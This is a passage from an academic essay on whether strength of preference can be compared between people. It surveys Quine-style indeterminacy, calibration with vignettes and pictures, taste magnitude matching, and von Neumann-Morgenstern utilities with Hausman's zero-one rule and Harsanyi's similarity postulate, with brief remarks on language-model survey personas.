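List borrows the distinction from W. V. Quine's work on translation. If a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears, the word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Either version can fit everything the speaker says if the rest of the translation is adjusted to match. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which is right. People still translate successfully, and routinely, because they settle on one scheme for reasons such as simplicity and custom. List argues that comparisons between people would likewise remain possible even if they were indeterminate, and he describes two ways of making them.

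A researcher can assume that preference intensity translates into some observable reaction at the same rate in everyone. Under this assumption, if Ana and Ben react equally to a switch from B to A, they gain equally from it. List distinguishes three attitudes to the assumption. A realist thinks it is true, perhaps because utility depends on physiology in the same way in all of us. A pragmatist, such as the economist John Harsanyi, adopts it as good scientific method, reasoning that we shouldn't assume hidden differences between people who are alike in every observable respect. A sceptic thinks science gives no reason to assume either that the rate is the same or that it differs.

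Alternatively, a society can pick two outcomes, such as severe deprivation and having plenty, and stipulate that moving from the first to the second counts as the same gain for everyone. Each person's preferences between gambles then determine where all other outcomes fall relative to those two, which produces a common unit. This is an ethical decision about how much weight people get, since somebody who felt everything ten times as strongly would count for no more than anyone else.

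Neither way makes raw ratings comparable. The pragmatist's rule forbids positing differences without a reason, but Benjamin and colleagues found differences in scale use, and that is a reason. Anyone who relies on simplicity therefore has to apply it to something other than the ratings.

Narens and Luce (1983), in *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability of Utility*, show that two people could agree completely about which of them minds more about something without comparing their intensities correctly. We seem to make such comparisons successfully every day. Couples, for example, often agree about which of them minds more, and they get better at it over the years, but their agreement does not establish that their comparisons are correct.

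Suppose there is one concert ticket, which has a utility of 30 for Ana and 20 for Ben in units that really are common. Ana mentally doubles Ben's utilities when she tries to put herself in his place, and Ben halves hers. Ana compares her 30 with an imagined 40, and Ben compares his 20 with an imagined 15. Both conclude that the ticket means more to Ben, and they are both wrong. They will also agree in every other case. In general, if Ana models Ben's utility as g(u_B), where g is any increasing function, and Ben models hers with the inverse function, then

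u_A ≥ g(u_B) exactly when g⁻¹(u_A) ≥ u_B,

so they always give the same answer. Narens and Luce go on to let the two people agree about joint benefits as well, for instance that a concert for Ana and a quiet evening for Ben would be better for the pair than the reverse. If both of them judge this by adding the two utilities, g has to be a straight line (given a wide enough range of outcomes). Its slope, which is the exchange rate between Ana's units and Ben's, can still be any positive number.

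Such agreement can arise easily if Ana announces her comparisons and Ben goes along with them, but their shared view then depends on where Ana happened to start. Narens and Luce suspect that much everyday agreement is accidental in this way, and they propose a test with three people. If Ana doubles Ben's utilities and Ben triples Cara's, then Ana should multiply Cara's by six. They expect that pairs who reached their agreements independently would usually fail this test, but they report no experiment and cite only the common experience of introducing two friends and being wrong about how they would get on. Failing the test would count against the comparisons being true, but passing would not show that they are. If everybody in a town had learned to count the complaints of the rich at half their value, the town would pass whatever the rich really felt.

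This shows that consensus is poor evidence of who cares more, though there may still be a fact of the matter. The same applies to language models, since they learn from what people write. A model trained on the town's newspapers could learn to discount the rich in the same way, and its agreement with the townspeople would then be as accidental as their agreement with one another.

### How thermometers escaped a similar circle

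A defender of calibration could accept that there is a circle and deny that it matters. Physicists also had to start in a circle when they measured temperature. A mercury thermometer requires a rule for converting the length of the mercury column into a temperature. To check that rule, physicists would have to know the temperature in a range of cases, but they need thermometers to find it out. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" because the conversion rule is a law of nature). The philosopher Bas van Fraassen describes the difficulty more generally. We need some idea of what a quantity is to say what counts as measuring it, but we can't develop that idea very far without measurements.

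In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Chang describes how scientists overcame this problem step by step, using each standard to justify trusting a new instrument and then using that instrument to correct the standard. He calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists began with the senses, which are good enough to tell that boiling water is hotter than ice. This gave them reason to trust thermoscopes, tubes without a numbered scale in which a fluid rises when it gets warmer. They could then use thermoscopes to correct the senses. If you have had one hand in cold water and the other in hot, a bowl of lukewarm water feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second, but a thermoscope gives a single reading. Thermometers with fixed points and numbers came later and improved on thermoscopes in the same way.

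In *Well-Being Coherentism*, Hersch argues that researchers should go back and forth between theories and measures of well-being, using each to criticize the other. He says philosophers tend to look for the correct theory first and leave measurement for later, while social scientists refine their measures without saying how these relate to well-being as a whole. By analogy, a designer might begin with personas that copy people's ratings and hope that later versions will correct the ratings.

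Whether this can work depends on why it worked for temperature. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Victor Regnault tested types of thermometer without assuming that any of them was right. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air thermometers. The test was informative because the readings could have differed, and some did. Hersch notes that Chang stresses that Regnault's strategy succeeded only because the circumstances were fortunate, and Hersch accepts that the same approach may not work for well-being.

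Regnault could also compare two thermometers by putting them in the same bath. Reporting functions can't be compared this way, because nobody can apply Ana's rating habits to Ben's preferences and see what number comes out. Ingelström and van der Deijl make the related point that the individual is necessarily part of the measuring apparatus in self-reports of happiness.

The trick with k doesn't work for temperature, because heat flows between objects. Suppose we multiply the temperature of one bucket of water by ten and re-mark its thermometer to match. The bucket will behave as before on its own, but once we pour some of its water into another bucket, the usual laws of heat flow will give the wrong answer unless we write special ones for that bucket. The corresponding change to Ben's utilities requires no special laws, since, as Jevons observed, his motives compete only with his other motives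 and never directly with Ana's.

This limits what coherence can achieve. Going back and forth between theory and data could reveal a lot about ratings, such as which questions people misunderstand or whether their scales are curved. But suppose researchers had a perfectly coherent account of Ben's ratings, choices and physiology. Multiplying his utilities by k and dividing all his conversion rates by k would give another account that fits the data just as well. To prefer the original, they would have to count it as simpler to treat Ben and Ana alike in some respect, which brings back a bridging assumption.

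### Fechner's shared physiology

The early measurement of sensation is a closer precedent than thermometry, because sensations are private too. Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, examines how Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, went about it in the nineteenth century. Fechner built on Ernst Heinrich Weber's finding that the smallest change in a stimulus that people notice is a constant fraction of the stimulus. If someone can just tell 110 grams from 100, they will need about 220 to notice a difference from 200. Fechner took each just noticeable difference as one unit of sensation. In this example, it takes about seven such steps to get from 100 grams to 200, and about seven more to get from 200 to 400. Sensation then grows with the logarithm of the stimulus:

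E = z·log R,

where E is the intensity of the sensation, R is the intensity of the stimulus and z is a constant.

Fechner had no independent measure of sensation to check that his steps were equal. He assumed that they were, and that they could be added together like grams. Luchetti points out a further assumption that critics have mostly overlooked, that all human beings share a common physiology. This assumption allowed Fechner to experiment largely on himself and treat the results as true of people in general. He repeated his trials many times and used statistics to deal with variation in his own judgements, but no number of trials on one person could show how that person differs from others.

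Luchetti considers Fechner's project a successful first step. In the 1950s, the psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to judge, for instance, when one sound was twice as loud as another. The results conflicted with Fechner's assumption that the steps were equal, and Stevens replaced the logarithm with a different formula. The circle led to predictions that proved wrong and that researchers could correct, so it was not vicious.

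That correction concerned how one person's sensations compare with each other. If Ana experiences every sound as twice as loud as Ben does, both will still pick out the same sound as twice as loud as another, so these judgements can't reveal the difference between them. Luchetti also remarks that an assumption such as shared physiology is much harder to justify when looking for differences between people than when looking for what they have in common. Fechner could reasonably set individual differences aside to discover a general law, but a designer weighing Ana's preferences against Ben's can't ignore them, because the ratio between their units determines the result.

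### Whether personas are an independent instrument

Eran Tal, a philosopher of measurement, uses "calibrating" an instrument to mean working out what its readings allow us to infer about the thing it measures. An ammeter's needle points at a number on a dial, and inferring the current from that number requires tested assumptions about the ammeter and the wire. In a happiness survey, the reading is the number a respondent ticks. Calibrating personas to survey data only makes one set of readings agree with another. Ingelström and van der Deijl accept that it may be much easier to calibrate a measure of self-reported happiness than one of happiness itself. They think the most promising way to get further is to develop adequate theories connecting happiness with behaviour or brain activity, which researchers don't yet have.

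Personas often disagree with human respondents, and researchers count this against the persona. Regnault, by contrast, counted disagreement between two of his mercury thermometers against mercury thermometers in general. If disagreement counts only against the persona, no result could show a fault in the human scale, so agreement can't show that the scale is sound. Using several language models instead of one wouldn't fix this, because they learn from much of the same text and may share the same faults. If they all keep too close to the middle of the scale, as the models in Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study tended to, they can agree with each other and still be wrong.

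A better argument for independence casts some doubt on premise 1. Language models learn from much more than survey answers. They read about what people sacrificed for their aims, what they quarrelled over and what they regretted for years, and they may have learned that a certain kind of person says "I'd quite like that" about things they would give up a career for. A model might therefore learn something about intensities that ratings don't show. But the people who wrote those texts had their own verbal habits, so a model would have to distinguish strong feelings from strong language, which is the original problem in another form. It might partly succeed by relying on descriptions of what people did.

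Calibration would then remove the adjustment that made the model useful. Suppose Ben uses a third as much of the scale as Ana, and a model infers this from a long interview with him. Asked to answer on Ana's scale, his persona rates A at 30 and B at 60, a gap of 30 points, which is correct in her units. Ben's own ratings are 40 and 50. A researcher who checks the persona against those ratings will find each answer off by 10 points, and adjusting the persona to match will shrink the gap from 30 points to 10. To justify leaving the persona's answers alone, the researcher would need evidence about Ben that doesn't come from his ratings.

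## Correcting people's ratings with shared vignettes, pictures and sensations

Ratings can provide some of that evidence if Ben rates something that is the same for everybody. Suppose a large group rates how dark three grey circles are from 0 to 100, and the average ratings are 20, 50 and 80. Ben rates the same circles 40, 50 and 60. If the circles look the same to him as they do to the others, he must be using the scale differently.

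His answers rise by 20 points where the average rises by 60, so his stretcher is 20/60, or 1/3. He agrees with the average at 50, so any rating r of his becomes

50 + 3·(r − 50)

on the average respondent's scale.

| | Average rating | Ben's rating | Ben's rating on the average scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale circle | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Medium circle | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Dark circle | 80 | 60 | 80 |
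| Outcome A | – | 40 | 20 |
| Outcome B | – | 50 | 50 |

If Ana rates the circles exactly as the average respondent does, her ratings of 80 and 60 need no correction. A led by 120 to 110 on the raw ratings, but after the correction B leads by 110 to 100.

This correction assumes that Ben sees the circles as other people do, and that he uses the scale the same way for his wishes as for the circles. Researchers have tried pictures, sounds, tastes and descriptions of people's lives as the shared thing to rate. The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together because the things people are most likely to perceive alike tend to have little to do with what they want.

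### Anchoring vignettes

Gary King, Christopher Murray and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this correction in 2004, in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. Respondents rate themselves and then rate invented people from short descriptions, called anchoring vignettes. For example, a vignette might describe Maria, who has a steady but dull job and sees her friends most weekends. One respondent rates Maria's satisfaction with life at 4 out of 5 and another rates it at 2. If both rate their own satisfaction at 3, the first places herself below Maria and the second places himself above her. The researcher concludes that the second respondent is more satisfied than the first, although they gave themselves the same rating.

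As Benjamin and colleagues explain, King and his co-authors make two assumptions. Response consistency means that each person uses the answer categories in the same way for the people in the vignettes as for themselves. Vignette equivalence means that, apart from random error, everyone perceives the same level of satisfaction in Maria's life. Vignette equivalence is the bridging assumption, because it connects different people's scales.

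Benjamin and colleagues summarise a criticism by the economist Angus Deaton, who doubts that people all perceive a vignette the same way. Respondents may differ in their empathy for Maria, and someone whose life is very different may be unable to imagine hers. The vignette also leaves out most of what matters, such as her health and her marriage, and respondents may fill these in from their own lives. Deaton points out that response consistency can be tested, because someone whose situation is the same as Maria's should give her the rating they give themselves.

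Filling in details from one's own life especially distorts comparisons of intensity. Suppose that the vignettes describe a respondent's own memory getting slightly worse or much worse, and that Ana minds forgetting things more than most people do. She will rate the two vignettes further apart than others will. A researcher who assumes vignette equivalence will attribute the extra spread to how Ana uses the rating scale and divide it out, which also removes the strength of feeling that made her different. In effect, the researcher has stipulated that losing one's memory matters equally to everyone, which may be a defensible ethical rule but isn't an empirical finding about Ana.

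### Grey circles and imagined lives

Benjamin and colleagues wanted calibration questions that required respondents to imagine less. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, between June and December 2022. Of the 5,970 people who finished the survey, 3,358 passed the quality checks and answered the demographic questions. Each respondent rated 33 aspects of their own life over the past year and answered 18 calibration questions, all on a slider from 0 ("lowest level possible") to 100 ("highest level possible").

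Nine of the calibration questions used pictures. Respondents rated the darkness of three circles, the curviness of three lines and the size of three regions on an invented continent. The researchers avoided anything with a natural physical scale, such as the percentage of a circle that is black, and anything that looks distinctly good or bad. The other nine were vignettes, in which respondents imagined their lives unchanged except for their ability to remember things, their access to information or the crime around them.

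People who rated the pictures higher on average also rated their lives slightly higher (a correlation of 0.12), and people whose picture ratings were more spread out also had more spread-out life ratings (also 0.12). The corresponding correlations for the vignettes were 0.39 and 0.46.

This doesn't show that vignettes are better. People may use the scale for imagined lives much as they do for their own, in which case vignettes reveal habits that circles can't. But people may instead be putting their own lives into the vignettes, as the instructions told them to. In a follow-up survey, the researchers dropped that instruction and asked about other people's lives, and the correlations were nearly identical. They take this to mean that respondents fill in the gaps from their own lives about as much whether or not they are told to. If so, Deaton's worry applies to ordinary vignettes too.

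### The linear model and its errors

The simple correction of Ben's ratings ignored mistakes. Benjamin and colleagues allow for two kinds. In their model, a person's rating r satisfies

r − γ = α + β·(w − γ + ε) + η.

Here w is the rating that the average respondent would give in the same state. For questions about well-being, the researchers call it common-scale well-being. The shifter α and the stretcher β are specific to each person, and γ is the point on the scale around which people stretch their answers. The error ε comes from judging the state itself, such as seeing a circle as darker than it is. The error η comes from turning that judgement into a number, and includes slips with the slider.

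Across the sample, the shifter had a standard deviation of about 8 points, and 95% of stretchers fell between 0.4 and 1.6. Someone at the upper end of that range spreads the same states over four times as many points as someone at the lower end. Ben, with a stretcher of 1/3, would be an unusual respondent. Age, income, education and the other demographic facts in the survey don't help much in predicting how someone uses the scale. They explained only 7% of the variation in shifters and 14% of the variation in stretchers.

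The errors are large. The slips alone have a standard deviation of about 16 points, and respondents put the three items in a trio in the intended order only 68% of the time. Suppose Ben had rated the dark circle at 72 instead of 60. His stretcher would be (72 − 40)/60, or about 0.53, and his 10-point preference for B would become about 19 points instead of 30. Ana's 20-point preference would then narrowly outweigh his, so a 12-point slip on one picture, less than one standard deviation, would have reversed the result.

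More pictures make the estimate of a person's stretcher more precise, but even with all 18 questions its standard error averaged 0.27, which is large when the estimates themselves have a standard deviation of only 0.38 across people. Correcting a rating also means dividing by the estimated stretcher, so an estimate that falls near zero by chance makes the correction far too large. Benjamin and colleagues therefore advise against correcting individuals' ratings.

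### Correcting an average without correcting each person

A designer who only wants an average can avoid much of this noise. On a single question, the average rating differs from average common-scale well-being by

mean(r) − mean(w) = cov(β, w),

where the covariance is positive if people with larger stretchers tend to be better off. The shifters drop out because they average zero by definition. To estimate the covariance, the researchers first work out how well-being varies with the stretcher, allowing for the noise in each person's estimate. They then average over the whole distribution of stretchers. Nobody has to know whether Ben's own stretcher is 1/3 or 1/2.

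Given ratings of two outcomes, a designer could estimate the corrected average for each and subtract one from the other. The calibration questions would still have to capture how people use the scale for those outcomes, but the designer wouldn't need a reliable correction for every citizen.

Benjamin and colleagues applied their methods to four questions, based on a British national survey, about life satisfaction, happiness, whether life feels worthwhile and freedom from anxiety. In almost every case the corrected average was higher than the raw one, because people with larger stretchers tended to be worse off. The correction barely changed how life satisfaction related to 29 personal characteristics, but it mattered more for freedom from anxiety. Different groups of people use the scale in much the same way around 70, the approximate average for life satisfaction, but differ more around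 55, where the ratings of freedom from anxiety lie.

The correction had a much larger effect on inequality. For all four questions, the variance of well-being fell by more than half after the researchers removed response error and differences in scale use. About four fifths of that reduction came from response error and only one fifth from scale use. The researchers took their estimate of the error from the calibration questions, because they couldn't use the well-being ratings themselves to separate error from real differences. They expect people to make larger errors in judging their lives than in judging circles, so the true variance may be lower still.

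### How far habits of scale use carry over

Researchers can use circles to correct ratings of happiness only if people have general habits of scale use that apply to both. Benjamin and colleagues tested this on 701 people, using 388 calibration questions on 60 topics. For each topic, they predicted people's scale use from the same people's answers on all the other topics. After allowing for response error, these predictions explained on average 56% of the variation in scale use for items rated around 70 and 60% for items rated around 54.

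Roughly three fifths of the differences in how people use the scale are general, and the other two fifths are specific to particular topics. Someone may use most of the scale for pictures and very little of it for anxiety. When the researchers left out the pictures and the vignettes about matters such as government corruption, the general share rose to about 76%. People may really use the scale more consistently across questions about personal life, or their own lives may be influencing their answers to all of those questions.

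The habits last for at least a few weeks. The researchers compared two rounds of answers from 2,472 people, given a median of seven weeks apart, and estimated that 55% of the variance in shifters and 89% of the variance in stretchers was persistent. This is encouraging for adding up preferences, because comparing totals depends on the stretchers, not the shifters.

### Checking the correction against height and weight

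Well-being has no physical unit, so Benjamin and colleagues tested their correction on height and weight. Respondents rated their height from 0 to 100 and, in another part of the survey, gave it in feet and inches. Before the correction, a one standard deviation increase in reported height went with a 0.49 standard deviation increase in the rating. After the correction, the figure was 0.85. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. Both figures would reach 1 if differences in scale use and the modelled errors were the only reasons for a mismatch.

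These improvements are impressive, but they test the stretcher less than they seem to. The researchers subtract from each person's rating the rating they would expect that person to give someone of average height. The remainder still contains the person's stretcher. They then divide this remainder by a standard deviation estimated after removing variation from response error and scale use. If that removal halved the variance, the division alone would raise 0.49 to about 0.69. The check therefore supports the correction for a whole population more than the estimate of any one person's stretcher.

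The latest public version of the paper dates from December 2023. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had it evaluated in November 2025, while the authors were still preparing a revision with data from the Understanding America Study, a large representative panel. One reviewer, Alberto Prati, wondered how well the correction would work with two or three calibration questions, about as many as most surveys have room for. The other, Caspar Kaiser, praised the method but wanted more diverse and reliable samples.

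In *Comments on Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity* (2026), Kaiser calls the adjustment's modest effect on regression results good news if it holds broadly, and asks whether it holds in other cultures. He also proposes repeating the analysis with different sets of calibration questions. If the results stayed the same, it would suggest people perceive the questions in roughly the same way. The results could also stay the same because people read their own lives into most of the questions, so varying the share of pictures would help separate the two explanations.

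### Curves that everyone shares

Calibration questions compare people with one another, so they can't reveal a distortion that everyone shares. Suppose everyone's rating is ten times the square root of how good they find an outcome, measured in units that are the same for everyone. Then nobody differs from the average on any calibration question, and the correction changes nothing. If one person rates A at 90 and B at 80, A is better for them by 81 − 64 = 17 units. If another rates A at 10 and B at 25, B is better for them by about 5 units. The total ratings favor B by 5 points, although A is better by nearly 12 units.

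There is little evidence on whether scales are curved. The Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, a pilot study with 128 respondents, found tentative support for roughly straight scales in the answers to several types of question. The sample was too small for clear estimates of whether different people's ratings are comparable. The institute also looked for a neutral point on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, respondents placed being neither satisfied nor dissatisfied at 5.3, and said they would be indifferent between being alive and being dead at 1.3. If everyone shared such a zero point, researchers could use it to compare levels of well-being, but they still wouldn't know whether a one-point difference means the same amount for everyone.

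Another approach is the cognitive interview, in which respondents explain to an interviewer how they chose their number. *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement* uses these interviews to examine the assumptions that scales are linear and that ratings are comparable between people and over time. The interviews may not show whether a respondent's scale is linear, because someone might mention landmarks, such as 5 being a pass mark, and still space their answers fairly evenly. Respondents also may not know how they arrive at a number.

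Researchers can't easily avoid the problem by using only the order of people's answers. The usual method, a statistical model called ordered probit, assumes that satisfaction follows a bell curve. In a paper on cognitive interviewing, Fabian and colleagues (2024) show that this assumption implies a straight scale whenever the ratings also follow a bell curve. Kaiser points out that curvature can especially affect relative magnitudes, which determine whether Ana's gain outweighs Ben's loss.

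### Matching tastes with sounds

Psychologists who study taste have the same difficulty with ratings, and their remedy involves comparing one sensation with another. One of them, Linda Bartoshuk, found that some people, whom she calls supertasters, experience tastes much more intensely than others. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Magnitude*, they also feel more burn from chili and more creaminess from ice cream. Bartoshuk argues that conventional scales hide these differences because a supertaster's scale expands along with their experience.

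Suppose the strongest taste a supertaster knows has an intensity of 150 in a common unit, while the strongest taste another person knows has an intensity of 100. Each treats their strongest taste as the top of a 100-point scale. If a cola produces 75 units in the supertaster and 50 in the other person, both rate it 50. If an ice cream produces 60 units in the supertaster and 50 in the other person, the supertaster rates it 40 and the other person rates it 50. The supertaster gives the ice cream a lower rating despite tasting it more strongly.

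Putting words on the scale doesn't solve this. Bartoshuk, Duffy and colleagues (2004), in *Valid across-group comparisons with labeled scales*, note that the relative distances between labels such as "strong" and "very strong" stay nearly constant, but the intensities they stand for depend on what is being rated. Very strong tea is a milder experience than a very strong toothache. If the range the labels cover can expand and contract from one kind of experience to another, it can also do so from one person to another. This matters in medicine, for example. Bartoshuk, Duffy and colleagues (2006), in *Psychophysics of sweet and fat perception in obesity*, point out that the comparisons that seem to show obese people experience sweetness and fat normally rely on the assumption that labels such as "extremely" mean the same intensity to everyone.

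In magnitude matching, people rate the taste alongside a sensation from another sense, such as the loudness of a tone. Suppose the supertaster, whose scale is wider, rates the tone at 33 and the other person rates it at 50. Both rated the cola at 50, so the supertaster finds the cola one and a half times as intense as the tone, while the other person finds them equally intense. If the tone is equally loud to both, the cola tastes one and a half times as sweet to the supertaster as to the other person.

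That "if" is the bridging assumption. To compare groups, researchers need only the weaker assumption that supertasters don't, on average, hear tones as louder or quieter than other people do. This seems plausible because there is no obvious reason for taste and hearing to vary together. Chili would make a poor standard, because supertasters may well feel more burn from it too.

A labelled magnitude scale spaces its verbal labels according to how far apart people perceive them to be. In the general version, the top is the strongest imaginable sensation of any kind, and participants often practise on sounds, lights and temperatures before they rate a taste. This prevents a supertaster from using their strongest taste as the top. The scale can compare groups if the strongest sensation their members can imagine is about the same on average. But somebody who felt everything more strongly would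 also have a higher top, so they would give the same ratings as anyone else.

Snyder, Prescott and Bartoshuk argue that a person's taste threshold, the weakest solution they can taste, gives a less complete picture than their ratings of stronger tastes. Two people may begin to notice sugar at the same concentration and still differ in how sweet they find a dessert.

Bartoshuk's critics reply in *On Self Reports*, from the Association for Psychological Science, that every method has flaws, and that psychologists learn more by combining several measures than by giving up adjective scales. They add that Bartoshuk herself doubts anyone will ever find a true standard. Combining measures would catch some errors. If researchers used a bright light as well as a tone, they could spot someone with poor hearing. But they couldn't spot someone who felt everything twice as strongly as other people, for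 the same reason that Stevens's judgements of loudness couldn't reveal such a difference.

Preferences are also harder to match than tastes. A researcher could ask Ben how loud a tone would have to be to match how much he wants outcome B, but the question may not have an answer. People can strongly prefer that a distant glacier survive without feeling anything as definite as a sound.

### What the circles leave out

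Pictures avoid most of the trouble with imagination, but they say little about how large people's feelings are. Suppose Ana and Ben each take 100 to mean the strongest wish they could ever have, and call the strength of that wish M. A wish of strength u then takes up u/M of the range. Let a and c be the person's general habits, which affect everything they rate. Their ratings of a wish and of a circle of darkness w are

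r(wish) = a + c·(100·u/M),

r(circle) = a + c·w.

With enough circles, a researcher can find a and c, but not M, because M does not appear in the second equation. The stretcher for wishes is 100·c/M, so the circles alone cannot determine it.

After the correction for circles, Ana's preference for A was worth 20 points and Ben's preference for B was worth 30. Multiplying each person's points by their own M/100 converts them to a common unit. If Ana and Ben have the same M, B wins. If Ana's M is 200 and Ben's is 100, her preference is worth 40 units and his is worth 30, so A wins. In general, A wins whenever Ana's strongest wish is more than one and a half times as strong as Ben's.

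Benjamin and colleagues rule out this possibility by assuming that a person's scale use for a well-being question equals their average scale use for calibration questions with similar ratings. In this example, that requires M to be the same for everyone. They call the corrected quantity "common-scale" rather than "true" well-being. They add that even a comparable scale would not be enough to compare the welfare of groups. The survey question would also have to measure utility as the researcher understands it, and someone would have to decide how to combine different people's utilities.

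A vignette about a strong feeling, such as a day of severe toothache, does involve M. But the researcher could learn M from the ratings only if they already knew how Ana's toothache compares with Ben's.

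## Choices and gambles as evidence of strength of preference

Choices give evidence of how strongly people prefer something without asking them to rate it. If Ana turns down B for a chance of A, she reveals something about how much she wants A. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out how to turn such choices into utilities.

### Utilities from gambles

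Take a third outcome, C, which Ana likes less than A or B. Offer her either B for certain or a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. She will take the gamble if p is close to 1 and B if p is close to 0, and somewhere in between she will be indifferent. Suppose that happens at p = 0.75. A von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function values a gamble at the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so

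u(B) = 0.75·u(A) + 0.25·u(C).

If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then u(B) = 0.75. For any p, rearranging gives

[u(A) − u(B)] / [u(B) − u(C)] = (1 − p) / p,

which is 1/3 here. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, explains the ratio as a balance of risks. Ana accepts a 25% chance of falling from B to C in return for a 75% chance of rising from B to A, so the fall must matter three times as much to her as the rise. One more gamble places each further outcome on the same scale.

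This works only if Ana's choices meet four conditions. She must be able to rank any two gambles. If she prefers one gamble to a second, and the second to a third, she must prefer the first to the third. No outcome can be so bad that she would refuse any risk of it, however small. And if she prefers one gamble to another, she must still prefer it when we mix the same chance of a third outcome into both.

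The numbers are fixed only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant. Let v = a + k·u, with k above zero. The value of the gamble becomes

p·v(A) + (1 − p)·v(C) = a + k·[p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(C)],

so v ranks all gambles exactly as u does. Utilities of 1, 0.75 and 0 for A, B and C describe the same choices as 80, 65 and 20. Squaring the utilities, however, would give 1, 0.56 and 0, and Ana would then be indifferent at 56% instead of 75%. Her gambles therefore rule out curved transformations, which a mere ranking of the three outcomes would not.

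Ratios of these utility differences may not be ratios of intensity. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, use the name "Bernoulli's hypothesis" for the view that they are, and note that Amartya Sen and John Weymark have contested it while John Broome has defended it. Perhaps Ana's preference for A over B is half as strong as her preference for B over C, and she holds out for 75% only because she dislikes risk. The next few arguments assume the hypothesis, since comparing people is hard even if it is true.

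### The missing exchange rate

Ben prefers B to A and also likes C least. Suppose he is indifferent between A for certain and an 80% chance of B with a 20% chance of C. Having A instead of B then costs him 0.20 of the distance between his B and his C, while it gains Ana 0.25 of the distance between her A and her C. If those distances are s(Ben) and s(Ana) in a common unit, A's lead in total utility is

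0.25·s(Ana) − 0.20·s(Ben).

A wins if Ben's distance is less than 1.25 times Ana's, and B wins if it is more. We cannot learn which is true from the gambles either of them takes, because multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten would not change any of his choices.

If Ana were offered gambles over what happens to Ben, her choices would show how much she cares about Ben getting B, not how much he cares. Having a planner choose for both of them doesn't help either. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a planner obeys the same axioms, and is indifferent whenever Ana and Ben both are, the planner's choices must follow a weighted sum of their utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

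### The zero-one rule

One way to set the exchange rate between people's utilities is to give everyone's best outcome a utility of 1 and everyone's worst a utility of 0. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that anyone who identifies well-being with the satisfaction of preferences has to accept this zero-one rule. Grilo (2026) published a summary of the paper under the same title. A language model wrote the summary, and Hausman thought it was accurate.

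On the view that Hausman examines, utility measures only how high the actual outcome is in a person's preference ranking. If Ana and Ben each get the outcome they rank lowest, none of their preferences are satisfied. Anyone who adds that Ana's worst outcome is worse than Ben's must mean something other than preference satisfaction, such as how bad she would feel. Sevilla rejects the rule but agrees that a theory based only on choices leads to it. If two people each have what they would choose over everything else, only information beyond their choices could show that one is better off than the other.

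Hausman's scale covers everything a person has conceived of, not just the options being compared, so we can't apply the rule directly to Ana's 0.25 and Ben's 0.20. If the distance from C to A is a fifth of Ana's whole range, her preference for A is worth 0.05. If the distance from C to B is a third of Ben's, his preference for B is worth about 0.067, and B wins. The rule also needs a best and a worst outcome, and someone who can always imagine something better has no best outcome to label 1.

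Most philosophers find the results unfair. Suppose a government brings everyone to 90% of their own range. Peter Hammond objected that a greedy person may need a mansion to get there, while an undemanding one may need only a garden. John Rawls complained that the rule would favor teaching people simple desires that are easy to satisfy. The rule also counts people who are good at imagining bliss as worse off, because their actual lives fall further short of the top of their range. In Sevilla's example, the rule treats two men at their best outcomes as equally well off, even though one is depressed and the other is happy.

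Hausman accepts that the rule is unfair and blames the theory of well-being that leads to it. One objection he answers involves chemists who label each liquid's freezing point 0 and its boiling point 1. At 25°C, water is then at 0.25 and ethanol at about 0.72, although they are equally hot. Hausman replies that ethanol really would be hotter if "hotness" meant position between freezing and boiling, and that the chemists have applied their concept correctly but need a better one.

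Weintraub (1996) argues in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* that Hausman fails to show that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preferences. She also rejects his premise that a conception of well-being is untenable if it doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons, because this standard would count against other plausible conceptions of the good too. Hedonism, the view that well-being consists of pleasure, seems to fail it. If one person enjoyed everything a thousand times more than anyone else, adding up pleasures would favor giving that person nearly everything. Many people find this unacceptable without concluding that pleasure isn't what makes a life go well.

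Hausman seems right that the rule follows if utility is nothing more than a position in a ranking. But whether Ana cares more than Ben is a question about more than positions. For that question, the rule is a bridging assumption that the distance from worst to best is equally intense for everyone, and we have no evidence for it. Other ways of standardising preferences give other results. For example, if we count only places in the ranking of A, B and C, then A and B tie, because Ana's preference for A and Ben's for B are worth one place each. Hausman objects to counting places because the number of alternatives between two outcomes depends on how finely we divide them up.

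### Harsanyi's similarity assumption

Harsanyi hoped to set the exchange rate with an assumption about psychology. Preferences have causes, such as biology and upbringing, and he supposed that people alike in all the relevant characteristics share a utility function. He called this the similarity postulate, according to *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (Gandjour, 2024).

Let V(x, r) be the utility of outcome x to anyone with characteristics r. Ana's utility function is then V with her characteristics filled in, and anyone exactly like her has the same one. But we can multiply V by a different positive number for each set of characteristics:

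V′(x, r) = k(r)·V(x, r).

People who are alike still share a utility function under V′, and everyone makes the same choices as before. So the assumption puts Ana on a common scale with her duplicates, but not with Ben. To compare Ana with Ben, we would need to know how V changes with r. Hausman objects that, although we have some idea of what causes people's preferences, we have no evidence for laws that relate different people's preferences to an impersonal measure. Harsanyi proposed conversion ratios to bring everyone's utilities into a common unit. Gandjour reports Weymark's criticism that these ratios only give everyone a uniform scale and don't capture intensity.

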